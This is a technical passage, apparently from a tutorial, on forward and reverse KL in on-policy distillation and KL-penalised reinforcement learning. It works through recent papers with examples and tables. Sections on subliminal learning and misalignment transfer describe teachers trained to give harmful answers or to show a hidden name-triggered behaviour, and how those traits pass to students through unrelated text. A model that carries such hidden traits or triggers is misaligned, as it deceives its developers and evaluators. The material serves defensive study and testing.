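For the reverse KL target, the geometric means are √(0.9 × 0.001) = 0.03 for A and C and 0.099 for B. Dividing each by their sum, 0.159, gives the last column. Forward KL produces a student that behaves like each teacher half the time, while reverse KL produces one that usually chooses B, which neither teacher would choose more than 10% of the time. The usual label "mode-seeking" would be misleading for reverse KL here, since the student favours a compromise over either teacher's favourite.

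Di, Li and colleagues use this difference to explain when on-policy distillation preserves an earlier skill. In their example, a question has ten possible answers. An expert teacher with weight 0.9 gives the correct one a probability of 0.99. The student's probability for it depends on the second teacher, which has weight 0.1 and divides its remaining probability equally among the wrong answers:

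| Second teacher's probability for the correct answer | Under forward KL | Under reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (no preference) | 0.901 | 0.980 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.891 | 0.862 |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 0.891 | 0.385 |

If the second teacher has no information about the correct answer, reverse KL keeps more of the expert's knowledge as long as the expert gives that answer a probability above about 76%. If the second teacher gives the correct answer a probability near zero, reverse KL can lose that knowledge despite the teacher's small weight, because one tiny probability can pull a geometric mean arbitrarily close to zero. A probability of 10⁻²⁰ would be extraordinary for one token but less so for a whole response. It puts the correct answer about 44 nats behind each wrong one, and a difference of 0.1 nats per token adds up to that gap over 440 tokens.

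Under reverse KL, the length of the response can also change which first token is more likely. In another of their examples, each token has two options, and the expert gives the correct first token a probability of 0.99. After that token, it gives one option a probability of 0.99 at every later step. After the wrong first token, it gives both options equal probability, as the second teacher always does. With the same weights as before, the forward KL target gives the correct first token a probability of 0.941 at any length. The reverse KL target gives it 0.984 in a one-token response but 0.845 in a 40-token response, and from 68 tokens onwards the wrong first token is more likely. This happens because the teachers' distributions are identical after the wrong first token, and a geometric mean gives more weight to responses on which the teachers agree. A token-level loss, which doesn't take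 later tokens into account, would keep the probability at 0.984.

Developers often avoid mixing teachers on the same prompt. Lin and colleagues describe a multi-teacher version of on-policy distillation that has become common for combining specialised models. The developer trains or selects a teacher for each domain, such as mathematics or coding. The student answers prompts from all domains, and a routing rule sends each answer to the teacher for its domain. The target for each prompt is a single teacher's distribution, so no averaging occurs.

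The student still uses the same parameters for every domain, so learning from the coding teacher can make it worse at mathematics. Lin and colleagues therefore score every token with all the teachers. If the scores all push the token's probability in the same direction, training moves it that way. If they conflict, training follows the score from the teacher for that domain, unless the other scores push strongly the other way, in which case the token has no effect. This version outperformed ordinary routing in their mathematics and coding tests, but it requires querying every teacher for every response.

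### The same model as teacher

The teacher can be the same model as the student, with extra text in its prompt. The student learns to give the same next-token probabilities without that text, which frees the space the text would otherwise occupy in every conversation. In 2021, Askell and colleagues at Anthropic used this method with forward KL and called it context distillation. Their prompt contained example conversations showing a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

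An earlier version of the model can serve as the teacher too. Thinking Machines fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on its internal documents to create a company assistant, then used the original Qwen3-8B to restore its ability to follow instructions:

| Model | Questions about the company | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| Fine-tuned on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| Fine-tuned on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
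| The same, then distilled from the original | 41% | 83% |

The distillation used general chat prompts and none of the documents. It recovered most of the lost ability without erasing the new knowledge. Mixing the original model's own chat responses into the fine-tuning data had not fully preserved the original score at any proportion.

Self-distillation methods from 2026 give the teacher information about the task. In *Multi-Rollout On-Policy Distillation via Peer Successes and Failures* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), the student attempts each problem eight times, and an automatic checker marks the attempts. The teacher then receives two successful attempts and one failed one, which the student does not receive, and scores another attempt token by token. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained this way solved an average of 61.8% of recent programming problems, more than with GRPO or with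 an earlier self-distillation method that uses feedback from the programming environment.

Yu and colleagues also tested whether the extra text helps the teacher score student attempts more accurately. They kept a set of attempts fixed, varied the extra text in the teacher's prompt, and compared its scores with the checker's verdicts. They could not test the teacher by having it solve the problem, because it could copy the answer from its prompt. The scores agreed best with the verdicts when the prompt included two successes and one failure.

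The choice of divergence is riskier here than with an outside teacher. Seeing a solution makes the teacher more certain, so its entropy falls and the student's follows. If the developer then updates the teacher to match the student, the next teacher starts with even lower entropy. Zucchet and Linderman trained Olmo 3 7B Instruct, an open model, on chemistry questions this way. Its entropy collapsed both with reverse KL and when the teacher was always the current student. A mixture of forward and reverse KL avoided the collapse when the teacher's weights were a slowly moving average of the student's. A frozen teacher behaved much like the slowly averaged one. As long as entropy did not collapse, the remaining settings changed accuracy by only a few percentage points.

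## Failures of distillation and unintended transfer of traits

A student can fail to acquire its teacher's skills even when the teacher is much stronger. It can also acquire traits that the developer did not mean to pass on. Four papers from 2026 describe ways that skills fail to transfer, all in on-policy distillation, where the student trains on its own responses. Unintended traits can transfer whether the student or the teacher generates the training text.

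### A loss that stops falling

*Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trained three students with seven teachers on coding and mathematics. Two teachers were copies of the student after further reinforcement learning, and the other five had more parameters than the student. Each run took 200 updates and used reverse KL over the student's 16 most likely tokens. The loss fell by an average of 96.2% with the reinforcement-trained copies, but by only 25.1% with the larger teachers.

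Two of the coding runs, both with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 student, show the contrast:

| Teacher | Loss at start | Lowest loss | Accuracy gain | Share of accuracy gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The student after reinforcement learning | 0.120 | 0.001 | 7.70 points | 77.4% |
| Qwen3 with 14 billion parameters | 0.136 | 0.081 | 0.75 points | 13.0% |

The runs started with almost the same loss, so the initial divergence would not have predicted which one would stall.

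To find why training stalled, Zhao and colleagues split the full gradient into g, which treats the prefixes as fixed, and h, which accounts for changes in which prefixes the student visits. Training follows only g, so with small steps the loss falls at a rate of |g|² + g·h. Progress can stall because g is small or because a negative g·h cancels |g|². They tracked the strength of g with the ratio |g|²/(2 × loss), calculated from the logged gradient norm. With the larger teachers, this ratio fell about tenfold while more than 60% of the loss remained. Cancellation does not explain the stalled coding run, where the estimated rate was positive at 19 of 20 checkpoints. It may have contributed in two mathematics runs, where the rate was positive at only 12 and 13 of 20 checkpoints.

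It is still unclear why the gradient weakens. The logged norm includes sampling noise, and a less noisy estimate for the stalled coding run stayed roughly stable after step 20. Reverse KL may contribute because its gradient is tiny on tokens the student almost never produces, or a small student may be unable to get much closer to the teacher. The shortlist of 16 tokens is a less likely cause, since using the full vocabulary gave similar results for the one student tested.

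Fine-tuning on the teacher's responses before distillation did not help. In two settings, final accuracies were 40.2% and 22.6%, compared with 42.7% and 22.7% for distillation alone. A teacher close to the student is easier to match, and Zhao and colleagues prove that under certain conditions the loss then keeps falling, but that teacher has to be trained first. A run that plateaus can still improve accuracy considerably. The largest gain of the seven runs, 22.8 points, came from a larger teacher whose student closed less than half of the gap.

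### Weaker guidance later in a response

On-policy distillation relies on the teacher to score text written by the student. Liu, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here*, tested how well this works by having a 32-billion-parameter teacher finish competition problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter student had started. As the student's part grew longer, the teacher reached the right answer less often and gave its most likely next token a lower probability. The teacher remained much more confident when continuing its own text, so length alone does not explain the decline. In training runs, raising the limit on response length from 3,000 to 9,000 tokens improved the student's performance, which levelled off at around 16,000 and was worse at 39,000.

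Liu and colleagues explain this through the gradient. As the teacher becomes less certain, its log-probabilities differ less between tokens, so the log-ratio depends mainly on the student's own probabilities. They argue that training then reinforces what the student already does, but the exact gradient implies the opposite. If the teacher's distribution is uniform, reverse KL equals a constant minus the student's entropy, so descent flattens the student's distribution. For a student with probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the gradient on the logits would be (0.312, −0.162, −0.150), so a descent step lowers the logit of the most likely token and raises the other two. Poor guidance late in a response could still do harm, but by making the student's distribution too flat.

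The proposed remedy adds a reward for tokens that leave the teacher confident at the next position. For each of the student's most likely candidates for a token, the program finds the highest probability that the teacher would give to any token that could follow, then compares the candidates on that number. To save compute, it does this only where the student is uncertain, at about 10% of positions for most of the run. A 7-billion-parameter student trained this way scored an average of 2.57 points higher across six benchmarks than with ordinary on-policy distillation. On AIME 2026, with responses of up to 39,000 tokens, it scored 4.92 points higher. However, confidence is an imperfect measure of good guidance, because a teacher can also be confident about repetitive or obvious text. Limiting the length of training responses is a simpler precaution.

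### Lost alternatives

A teacher may also be uncertain because several continuations are good. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* compared an 8-billion-parameter teacher with a 1.7-billion-parameter student trained on-policy with reverse KL. On competition problems, 18.5% of the teacher's tokens and 6.8% of the student's had an entropy of at least 1. The student had become more certain than its teacher at points where a solution could continue in several ways.

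The paper also argues that reverse KL gives an unstable signal in these places. In a toy test with 80 possible outputs, the student's most likely output changed about 84 times when the teacher's distribution was spread out and about 7 times when it was peaked. This test probably overstates the problem. The student could sample only its ten most likely outputs, which cover part of a spread-out teacher's probability, so the average reward was always negative. Each update changed only the sampled output's logit, whereas the true gradient also adjusts the others and cancels a constant reward. The logits of sampled outputs therefore tended to fall until other outputs overtook them.

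The proposed remedy keeps reverse KL everywhere and adds forward KL, computed over the teacher's 16 most likely tokens, where the teacher's entropy exceeds 0.8. Compared with ordinary on-policy distillation, it raised the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts by 1.37, 2.39 and 5.05 percentage points for students with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Their average accuracy rose by 1.16, 0.99 and 1.80 points. For the two larger students, the first gain was more than twice the second, as one would expect if they had kept more alternative solutions.

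The teacher's entropy can be high because several continuations are good or because of the confusion that Liu and colleagues measured. Adding forward KL late in a poor response could train the student to copy that confusion. Developers can check for this by comparing the teacher's entropy on the student's text with its entropy on its own text at the same length.

### Continuing a mistake

When a student's response contains an error, the teacher predicts each later token from a context that includes the error. The loss can penalise the token that introduced the error, but if that token comes 100 tokens into a 1,000-token response, the remaining 900 train the student to continue from the error. Matching the teacher on those tokens reduces the divergence but does not necessarily lead to a correct answer.

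Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting or Continuing?*, tested this by training a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 student with a 4-billion-parameter teacher on 904 problems that the student solved at most 75% of the time. They tried full fine-tuning and several ways of steering a frozen student, with KL in both directions. All eight configurations in their main comparison lowered accuracy, although the training KL kept falling. Eight results would all point the same way by chance less than 1% of the time (sign test, p = 0.0078).

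That figure overstates the evidence. The statistical test assumes independent results, but many of the configurations share a student, a training set and a set of only 30 test problems. The untrained student itself scored 46.7%, 40.0% and 40.0% in three evaluations, so one baseline score that was high by chance could make several comparisons negative. Three runs of the same configuration with different random seeds changed accuracy by −6.7, −20.0 and 0.0 points.

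The same code improved a weaker student on easier problems, from 43.6% to 48.2% on 1,319 test questions, so a general bug is unlikely. But that experiment used a different student, teacher and set of problems. Training the original student on a mix of problems it solves and problems it fails would test the explanation more directly.

Yang and colleagues found no way to fix training on failures alone. Training on reference solutions lowered accuracy by 11.7% in one run. Yet the student often succeeded when its prompt included the solution, which raised accuracy by 26.9 points on problems it did not reliably solve. For now, the practical precaution is to include problems that the student often answers correctly, and to measure accuracy separately on those it initially fails.

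### Is the log-ratio necessary?

Lin and colleagues question the loss itself. Their sign rule, described in the previous section, replaces each token's log-ratio with +1 or −1. Across seven student-teacher pairs, using the signs gave average scores within about one point of those from the log-ratio.

Lin and colleagues also tested which tokens matter, using the mathematics pair in which the student started at 42.0%. Giving +1 to every token except those the student strongly overproduced raised its score to 64.3%, about as high as the log-ratio did. When the overproduced tokens, less than 5% of the total, also received +1, the score was only 40.3%. They conclude that only tokens with large disagreement need to move towards the teacher, and that the rest can move the wrong way.

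A simpler explanation is that the score function averages to zero. Giving every token a weight of +1 therefore produces a zero gradient on average, so the updates in the failed run were only noise. For the same reason, giving +1 to all tokens except the overproduced ones is, on average, the same update as giving −1 to the overproduced ones alone. Lin and colleagues found that this version works too. The rewards on the other tokens cancelled out, so those tokens were not really moving the wrong way.

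Lin and colleagues suggest that the size of each correction matters little because similar situations recur throughout training. If the student's probability for a token is too low, repeated +1 rewards raise it until it passes the teacher's, and then the reward changes sign. They recorded 61,440 prefixes during training and compared the teacher's internal representations of them. For 29.5% of the prefixes, the representation had a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 with that of a prefix from a different problem, where 1 means the same direction.

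These results are evidence against the usual estimator more than against the objective of matching the teacher. Matching the teacher is still the optimum under the sign rule, which avoids the very large weights that a sampled log-ratio can produce. Comparing the sign rule with the exact KL over the vocabulary would show whether the log-ratio's size is useful without that sampling noise.

The choice of objective matters more when the student cannot match the teacher. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.1, the log-ratio of the student's probability to the teacher's is 0.69 when the teacher's probability is 0.05, and 18.4 when it is one in a billion. Both values are positive, so only their size distinguishes the two cases. This is a reason to keep KL if the developer wants the student to avoid what the teacher almost never does.

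### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can acquire a trait from text with no apparent connection to it, an effect they named subliminal learning. In one experiment, they prompted a teacher to love owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and filtered out explicit references to the trait. A student from the same base model also favoured owls after fine-tuning on the remaining numbers. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, note that the preference did not transfer between base models, such as from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

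Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain why a shared starting point matters. As Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) summarise it in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, under suitable conditions, training on the teacher's outputs moves a student with the same initial weights in a direction aligned with the teacher's own change.

For a KL loss, this follows from the quadratic approximation in the section on the gradient. Suppose the teacher has moved a small distance Δ from the shared initial weights. The student's divergence from it is about ½ ΔᵀFΔ, where F is the Fisher matrix averaged over the text used for distillation. A gradient step with learning rate η moves the student by ηFΔ. The inner product of this step with the teacher's change is

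Δ · ηFΔ = η ΔᵀFΔ ≥ 0

because F has no negative eigenvalues. If Δ came from one small gradient step on some loss, such as a loss that rewards naming owls, then to first order the student's step cannot increase that loss either. This is true whatever the distillation text is about. The effect may be zero, though, and the argument covers only small steps.

A model with two parameters, a and b, both starting at zero, shows how the trait can pass from teacher to student. The log-odds of naming an owl are a + b, and the log-odds of writing an odd number are a. Training the teacher to name owls raises both parameters to 0.4, so it names an owl 69% of the time and writes an odd number 60% of the time. Training a student only to match the teacher's rate of odd numbers raises a to 0.4 and leaves b at zero, so the student names an owl 60% of the time, up from 50%. In a student with different internal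 connections, the log-odds of naming an owl might be b − a, and the same training would lower the rate of naming owls to 40%.

In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), adding the same random noise to the weights of the teacher and the student made transfer considerably stronger, presumably because the noise created more accidental connections that both models shared.

### Replications and limits

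*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) reproduced the animal experiment with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, but the effect varied across other preferences, chess moves and another model. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) found that transfer depends on LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices instead of all the weights, and disappears with full fine-tuning. But Tang and colleagues observed transfer with full fine-tuning in a model with 160 million parameters. The effect is evidently sensitive to training settings, so a negative result with one configuration is weak evidence about another.

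Tang and colleagues also tested whether the models need a shared starting point. They fine-tuned students on number sequences from teachers that favoured an animal and compared them with control students trained on an unmodified model's numbers:

| Relation between teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
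| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

The increase is in the probability of naming the target animal. Chance alone would rarely put more than about 4% of students above every control, so transfer does not require a shared starting point. Transfer is much weaker without one, however. Some of the strongest results between different models came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), three animal preferences did not transfer at all between OLMo and Qwen models.

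More complex traits can also pass between models with the same base. Dubiński and colleagues taught a teacher to predict the outputs of a small, randomly initialised neural network, then trained a student on word lists and general answers without digits. The student's predictions explained 38% of the variation in the network's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher's and 27% for a simple linear formula. This required training the student on the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens, as a student trained only on sampled tokens explained none of the variation.

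They then trained a teacher to answer in French when a prompt contained a female name. A student trained on the teacher's number sequences answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with female names and for none with male names. An evaluation with only male names would have missed the trait.

### Transfer through the teacher's scores

On-policy distillation can transfer misalignment even though the teacher only scores tokens that the student has sampled. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) found this in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, using teachers that they had trained to give harmful answers. The students started from the same aligned models and trained on benign prompts. The effect was stronger than with ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's responses, and comparable to training on the teacher's full probabilities for those responses. The choice of prompts changed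 how much misalignment the student acquired, but the teacher determined the tasks on which the misalignment was strongest.

Tang and colleagues found that on-policy reverse KL can also transfer preferences between unrelated models. A preference for bears transferred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. In a comparison of small models, a shared starting point did not consistently help transfer, whereas it does help when the training data are number sequences.

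Much of this transfer may come from an explicit signal. Filters kept the animal's name out of the text, but a loss over the full vocabulary still includes the teacher's probability for that name at every position. Tang and colleagues tested this using forward KL on the teacher's ten most likely tokens. Removing 43 animal-name tokens from the loss greatly reduced but did not eliminate transfer within the same model. It eliminated almost all transfer from a 160-million-parameter teacher to a 410-million-parameter student.

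### Distilling after unlearning

Distillation can also leave an ability behind. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained a small language model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a second model, the oracle, on English alone. They then used KL to train two students to match the oracle, one starting from the bilingual model and the other from random weights. The distillation loss approached zero for both.

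They then fine-tuned all three models on Korean for up to 500 steps. The student initialized from the bilingual model relearned Korean quickly, while the randomly initialized student learned it at about the same rate as the oracle. Training the first student to match the oracle's outputs had hidden its knowledge of Korean without removing it from the weights. The second student had started with no knowledge of Korean and gained none from the oracle's outputs.

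In practice there is no oracle, so developers use unlearning, which trains a model to stop using an ability. Lee and colleagues applied three unlearning methods and distilled each resulting model into a fresh student with forward KL. The students relearned the ability more slowly than the teachers, but their resistance to relearning depended on the quality of the unlearning. In arithmetic, one unlearned teacher kept 80% accuracy on addition and subtraction and had 1.3% on the unwanted multiplication and division. Another had 62% and 6.8%, and its student resisted relearning less.

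Training a student from scratch is expensive. A cheaper version, UNDO, damages the unlearned model's weights and then repairs the model by distillation:

θ = (1 − α) θ_unlearned + αβN

N is random noise, β sets its scale, and α sets how much of the original weights to replace. Damaging the weights more makes the model more resistant to relearning but requires more distillation. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as resistant as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, and used 60–80% of the compute that retraining took. The main tests used small models and a known unwanted ability, which the unlearning step has to target.

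### When the team does not trust the teacher

These findings are compatible because they concern different properties of the teacher. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, the teacher's outputs no longer showed the unwanted ability, so a randomly initialized student had little to learn it from. In subliminal learning, the teacher still has the trait, which alters its probabilities even on unrelated text. Random initialization therefore protects better against abilities the teacher no longer shows than against tendencies that still affect its predictions.

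Even that protection may weaken during training. Tang and colleagues found that a student acquired almost no preference after 2,000 steps of pretraining but could acquire one after 4,000. A student distilled from scratch might undergo the same change while it is still learning from the teacher.

A team that cannot fully trust a teacher should therefore use a student with a different origin from the teacher's where it can, and unlearn known hazards before distilling. It should filter the text and also remove tokens that name a known trait from the loss. None of these measures covers a trait nobody has thought to look for. The team also needs to test the student, because Tang and colleagues found that equally biased teachers can pass on very different amounts of bias. The most informative comparison is with a control student trained the same way by a teacher without the suspected trait.

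### What to log during a run

- Forward and reverse KL on the student's responses, by position as well as on average.
- The squared gradient norm divided by twice the loss, with an estimate of the sampling noise.
- The entropy of both models at the same positions, and the teacher's entropy on its own responses of similar length.
- The teacher's accuracy when it completes student responses cut off at several lengths.
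- Held-out accuracy, separately for problems that the student could and could not solve at the start, with several random seeds.
- Results on tests for unwanted traits, including prompts with possible triggers, for both the student and its control.
- After unlearning, how quickly saved checkpoints relearn the removed ability.

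## Penalising a policy for leaving its reference in reinforcement learning

A distilled student should end up matching its reference. In reinforcement learning, the policy should improve on its reference, and the KL term limits how far it moves in doing so. The policy P earns a reward R(y) for each response, either from a model that predicts human ratings or from a program that checks the answer. The objective to maximise is

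J(P) = (average of R(y) over responses drawn from P) − β · KL(P‖Q)

where β is the price, in units of reward, of each nat of divergence. Jaques and colleagues used this objective in 2017 to fine-tune networks that generated melodies and molecules, and Ziegler and colleagues applied it in 2019 to language models that learned from human preferences. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* traces the mathematics further back, to control theory.

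The best policy depends only on the ratio of the rewards to β, so doubling both leaves it unchanged. A value of β is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the rewards. Whether a program optimises this objective also depends on where it puts its KL estimate, as explained in the section on sampling.

### The target distribution

If the policy could represent any distribution, the one that maximises J would be

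P\*(y) = Q(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ Q(y) · exp(R(y)/β)

This target distribution starts from the reference and multiplies the probability of each response by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. To check that it is the best choice, take the reverse KL from any policy P to P\*:

KL(P‖P\*) = average over P of [log P(y) − log Q(y) − R(y)/β] + log Z
= KL(P‖Q) − (average reward)/β + log Z
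= log Z − J(P)/β

Rearranging gives J(P) = β · [log Z − KL(P‖P\*)]. Z depends on the reference, the rewards and β, but not on P. Maximising the objective therefore minimises the reverse KL to P\*, and the highest possible value is β log Z. If the policy cannot represent P\*, maximising the objective still brings it as close to P\* as it can get in reverse KL.

Korbak and colleagues (2022) interpret the result as Bayesian inference. The reference is the prior, exp(R(y)/β) acts as the likelihood of the evidence from the reward, and the target is the posterior. On this reading the KL term helps define the target, because without it the best policy could put all its probability on a single top-scoring response.

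In the three-token example, let Q = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and give a reward of 1 to token C and 0 to the others. At β = 1, the factor for C is e ≈ 2.718, so the unnormalised weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.544. Dividing by their sum gives a target policy of (0.372, 0.223, 0.405). The objective is 0.295 for this target and 0.2 for a copy of the reference. A policy that always chose C would get the full reward, but its divergence would be 1.609 nats, so its objective would be −0.609. At β = 0.1, the factor for C is e¹⁰ ≈ 22,026, and the target gives C a probability of 0.9998.

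### Direct preference optimisation

The formula for the target also leads to a method with no separate reward model and no sampling during training. Rafailov and colleagues introduced it in 2023 as direct preference optimisation (DPO). Solving the formula for the reward gives

R(y) = β log [P\*(y) / Q(y)] + β log Z

DPO learns from pairs of responses in which a person preferred y₊ to y₋. It assumes that the probability of this preference is σ(R(y₊) − R(y₋)), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ). When we substitute the expression for the reward, β log Z appears in both terms and cancels, which matters because Z is a sum over all possible responses. Putting the trainable policy P in place of P\* and taking the negative log-probability of the observed preference gives the loss

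−log σ( β log [P(y₊)/Q(y₊)] − β log [P(y₋)/Q(y₋)] )

In the example with β = 1, C has a reward 1 higher than A, so people would prefer C 73% of the time. With many such comparisons, the loss is lowest when C's log-ratio exceeds A's by 1. The target satisfies this, since C's log-ratio is 0.705 and A's is −0.295.

The loss never measures the divergence from Q, so it restrains the policy less than the derivation implies. A policy with probabilities (0.05, 0.896, 0.054) has the same difference in log-ratios between C and A, even though it has moved most of the probability of A and C to B. Only comparisons that include B would rule it out. If the data contain each comparison only once, the preferred response wins every time, so the loss keeps falling as the difference grows, whatever the value of β.

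### A forward-KL penalty

For a penalty of β · KL(Q‖P), setting the derivative with respect to each P(y) to zero, subject to the probabilities adding up to one, gives the optimum already used in the section on sampling:

P(y) = β Q(y) / (Λ − R(y))

where Λ is a constant, larger than every reward, that makes the total equal one. For the example, the two penalties have these optima:

| β | Reverse-KL penalty | Forward-KL penalty |
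|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.372, 0.223, 0.405) | (0.345, 0.207, 0.447) |
| 0.1 | (0.0001, 0.0001, 0.9998) | (0.049, 0.029, 0.922) |
| 0.01 | A and B together: about 10⁻⁴³ | (0.005, 0.003, 0.992) |

At β = 1, the forward penalty gives the rewarded token slightly more probability than the reverse penalty does. As β falls, the probability of the other tokens shrinks exponentially under the reverse penalty but only in proportion to β under the forward penalty.

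GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) prove in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that each update under the reverse penalty follows the gradient of a reverse KL to a fixed target, whereas the update under the forward penalty is not the gradient of a forward KL to any fixed target. The usual intuitions about forward KL therefore need not apply to the forward penalty. Minimising a true forward KL to P\* requires samples from P\*, which are hard to get. A common approximation is to sample from the model, keep the high-reward responses and fine-tune on them.

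### What the target implies for diversity

Reinforcement learning often makes a model more accurate on its first attempt while reducing the variety of its answers. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the objective itself asks for this. Under the reverse penalty, the target's log-odds for any two responses are

log [P\*(y₁)/P\*(y₂)] = log [Q(y₁)/Q(y₂)] + [R(y₁) − R(y₂)] / β

If the reference gives two responses equal probability and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at β = 0.001 the log-odds are 100, so the higher-reward response is about 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. A learned reward model rarely gives two good answers the same score, so a difference that is mostly noise can determine which one keeps nearly all the probability.

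When two responses have equal rewards, the second term is zero and their odds stay the same as in the reference. If the reference produces one correct solution 15 times as often as another, so does the target, however small β is. The forward penalty also preserves the odds, because equal rewards make the denominators equal. In the table above, A and B keep their ratio of 5 to 3 in every row.

When both the rewards and the reference probabilities differ, β determines which response the target favours. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this in a simulation with two high-reward regions. The first had a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of −4.05 under the reference, and the second had a reward of 1 and a log-probability of −5.95. The formula predicts that the preference will switch at β = 0.25/1.9 ≈ 0.132, and the trained policy switched between β = 0.15 and β = 0.1.

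The 2025 version of the paper concludes that the type of KL matters less for diversity than β, the rewards and the reference probabilities. The abstract of the version accepted at ICLR 2026, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, drops that comparison and lists the type of penalty among the things that shape the target. The later wording is safer because the type of penalty can greatly affect diversity. For two responses that are equally likely under the reference, with rewards of 1 and 0.9, a forward penalty at β = 0.001 gives odds of about 200 to 1 in favour of the better one. Both penalties concentrate on the better response, but 200 samples would probably include the other one under the forward penalty, and no feasible number would under the reverse penalty.

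### Changing the reward to change the target

GX-Chen and colleagues propose a correction called Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). It chooses a threshold for good responses and takes as its anchor z the good response that the reference finds most probable. Every other good response then gets the reward

R(z) + β · [log Q(z) − log Q(y)]

The bonus exactly offsets the lower reference probability, so the target gives all good responses the same probability. Suppose B and C are both correct, and the rewards for A, B and C are 0, 1 and 1. At β = 0.1, the ordinary target gives B 60% and C 40%. MARA takes B as the anchor and raises C's reward to 1.041, so the target gives each 50%. In practice, the program picks the anchor from the current batch, which takes a few lines of code.

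They first tried MARA on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that had to write either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. Under the ordinary penalty, across several values of β, all but one run ended up writing only one of the numbers. With MARA, many runs learned to write both about equally often. In a test on creative questions, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model gave these results, where the reward comes from a model not used in training:

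| Training | Reward on test questions | Distinct kinds of answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.17 | 4.01 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse penalty | 1.45 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward penalty | 1.60 | 4.62 |

The standard errors are about 0.1 for the reward and 0.25 for the number of kinds, so only the forward version clearly increased variety. Neither version improved a measure of how much the answers differ in meaning. In a drug-design task, MARA found 4% more high-scoring molecules than the standard method at one threshold and 11% more at a stricter one, but the 11% difference is within the variation between runs.

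With this correction, the reference no longer favours fluent answers over strange ones among responses above the threshold. For these responses, the bonus cancels the log Q(y) term in the KL penalty, which leaves only a reward for spreading probability across them. A bad response that wrongly earns a high reward therefore gets the same boost as a real solution. MARA also equalises the probabilities of individual responses rather than methods of solution, so a method with many possible wordings can still dominate.

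### The case against the direction

Other researchers blame reverse KL itself, which can stay small even when a policy drops most of what the reference does, as the examples of mode-seeking showed. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, argue that the penalty should use forward KL or the Jensen–Shannon divergence instead. Their method, DPH-RL, first has the reference attempt each problem eight times. On problems the reference nearly always solves, the model trains only to stay close to the reference's stored correct answers. On the rest, it trains on the reward with no penalty.

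They trained Llama 3.1 8B to write database queries and tested it on questions like those in training (Bird), on a different collection of databases (Spider), and on mathematics. All figures are percentages:

| Training | Bird, one attempt | Bird, within 16 attempts | Spider, within 16 attempts | Mathematics, within 8 to 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4 | 75.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5 | 67.7 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
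| DAPO, no penalty | 60.0 | 69.0 | 76.7 | 52.6 |
| Reverse-KL penalty | 60.0 | 71.8 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| DPH-RL, forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 85.7 | 61.0 |

DAPO is a variant of GRPO that has no KL term. On Bird, the reverse penalty and the forward version of DPH-RL are almost equal, and both preserve more than training without a penalty. The forward version is much better on the other two tests. On mathematics, the reverse penalty does worse than no penalty.

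However, Li and colleagues changed more than the direction of the divergence. DPH-RL trains on the reference's correct answers, while an ordinary reverse penalty acts only on the policy's current outputs. The benefit may come from rehearsing those correct answers. In one variant, the rehearsed set contained only the 692 problems, out of 8,958, that the reference had solved in all eight attempts. The Jensen–Shannon version then reached 73.5% on Bird and 87.2% on Spider within 16 attempts. Running the same rehearsal with reverse KL would show whether the benefit comes from the rehearsal or the direction.

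Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, make a similar argument about long training runs. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO until its score on AIME 2024 was about to decline, then continued with different penalties, using that best checkpoint as the reference. With β at 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, the penalty only delayed the decline. With β = 1, the score neither declined nor improved. As β increased, the reverse KL from the reference fell sharply and the forward KL fell much more slowly, as one would expect if the policy were dropping some of the reference's solutions.

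They attribute this to the mode-seeking nature of reverse KL, but their comparison of two estimators weakens that explanation. In the main runs, the loss included k3, whose average gradient at each prefix is that of the forward KL. They repeated the experiment with k2, which gives the reverse-KL gradient, and saw the same pattern. So the decline occurred with the gradient of either KL direction, computed at prefixes the policy wrote.

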